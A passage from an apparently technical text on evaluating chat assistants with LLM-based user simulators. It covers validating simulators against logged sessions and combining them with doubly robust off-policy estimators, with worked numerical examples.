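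Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate the people in their 909 conversations about maths problems and documents. They grouped the conversations by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, then checked whether ratings from the simulated sessions agreed with the human ratings. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles also shortened the simulated maths messages from about 90 words to 24, against 16 for real users. A simulated maths conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

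Those correlations probably overstate how well the method would predict a new assistant's ratings. GPT-4o wrote the profiles after reading the finished conversations, and they included how the user gave feedback and asked for clarification. Someone with a confusing tutor would ask for more clarification, the profile would record this, and the simulator would repeat it with the same tutor. A better test would use profiles from conversations with one assistant to predict the ratings of another. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the rating rather than the simulator. GPT-4o also did the rating, and its ratings of the real maths conversations correlated at only 0.83 with the human ones.

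Training simulated users on real messages makes them sound more human, but doesn't necessarily make them react at the right moments. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained Gemma models on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. The largest model's similarity to human writing rose from 0.51 to 0.86, where 1 means its text has the same statistical properties as human messages. They also scored how well simulators predicted when a user would criticise the assistant, counting both missed criticisms and false alarms. The smallest model improved from 57 to 72 out of 100, but the largest only from 72 to 74. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such training, scored highest at 79. Its score may be inflated, because it also decided which messages counted as criticism.

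In that test, each simulator wrote the next message after a reply from the log, so the test measures the error in T̂ for the old assistant's replies. The bound on a new assistant's value depends on the error for the new assistant's replies. A simulator can be accurate for one assistant's replies and inaccurate for the other's, as the example with the probability of 0.7 showed.

### Checking a simulator against real answers

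If the old assistant chose its replies partly at random, an analyst can use the log to detect a bad simulator by comparing simulated and logged answers separately for each reply. In 1,000 logged sessions of the order example, 180 of the 200 users who received A gave their number. That is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so a simulator that predicts 70% is clearly wrong. Comparing average rewards would miss the problem, because the simulated average of 0.325 is well within the margin of 0.03 around the logged 0.335.

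Later in a session, the comparison should focus on the histories that the new assistant would produce, which the analyst can do by weighting each logged answer by its cumulative weight ρ_{1:t}. With free text, these weights are as unmanageable as before. A company with logs from several assistants can instead leave one out, as in the shoe-shopping experiment, and check whether the simulator predicts how people responded to it. The most informative assistant to leave out is one that differs from the others about as much as the new version does.

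For replies that resemble nothing in the log, only new data will help. Suppose the shop lets 100 customers use the new assistant. About 80 of them receive A, and 72 of those, or 90%, give their number. The margin of error is about 7 points, which excludes the simulator's 70%. The success rate is 88%, with a margin of 6 points, which only just excludes the simulated 80%. The developers can also compare the users' answers to see what to fix.

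Overall averages can also hide errors that cancel out. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) therefore groups τ-bench tasks by difficulty and calculates

Σ_i w_i · |s_i(people) − s_i(simulator)|

where s_i is the assistant's success rate at difficulty level i and w_i is the weight of that level. If half of the tasks are easy and succeed 80% of the time with people but 90% with the simulator, and the other half succeed 40% and 30% of the time, both averages are 60%. The measure is 10 points.

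The study sorts tasks into six levels by how often the assistant succeeded in five simulated runs. Anyone who copies this method should calculate the simulator's success rates from separate runs. Otherwise, a task that failed all five times by bad luck would count as having a success rate of zero, and even a perfect simulator would appear to differ from people.

### A simulator as the value model

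An analyst can combine simulated and logged answers in the doubly robust estimator, which accepts any prediction of how a session will end, including a simulator's. For a logged history h_t and reply y_t, the analyst lets the new assistant and the simulator finish the conversation several times. The average reward is Q̂(h_t, y_t). Replacing y_t with new replies from the target policy gives V̂(h_t). The simulated turns affect only these predictions, and the correction still uses what the real user did after the logged reply.

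With the simulator that says 0.7 instead of 0.9, the predicted values are 0.85 after A and 0.6 after B, and the starting estimate is 0.80. If its later predictions are exact, the correction adds

0.8 × (0.95 − 0.85) + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0.08

which gives the true value of 0.88. The variance per session is 0.28, compared with 0.254 for a perfect simulator and 5.37 for importance sampling alone. A moderately wrong simulator does little harm here, as long as the log has overlap and the ratios are correct.

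This protection disappears if the simulator is given information from later in the logged session. Suppose its input includes a label for whether the real user gave the order number. It then predicts 1 for users who did and 0.5 for users who didn't, whichever reply the assistant sends. These predictions match what happened in the log, so the correction averages zero and the estimate stays at 0.67, even with perfect importance ratios. The predictions for turn t may use h_t, y_t and facts fixed before the session, but nothing that came later.

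For whole replies in free text, the correction from the log is usually close to zero, so the result is nearly the same as the simulator's own estimate. A small live test works better because the new assistant writes every reply and all the ratios are 1. The analyst simulates sessions for many logged opening messages, then adds the average difference between real and predicted rewards in the live sessions.

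The number of live sessions this saves depends on how well the simulator's predictions distinguish easy openings from hard ones. Suppose half of the customers have easy problems, which the new assistant solves 95% of the time, and half have hard ones, which it solves 45% of the time. A simulator that predicts 100% and 50% is five points too high, but the live sessions correct that error. Because its predictions separate the easy cases from the hard ones, the variance per live session falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, and the company needs about 30% fewer live sessions for the same precision. If every opening message were the same, as in the order example, the simulator would save no live sessions.
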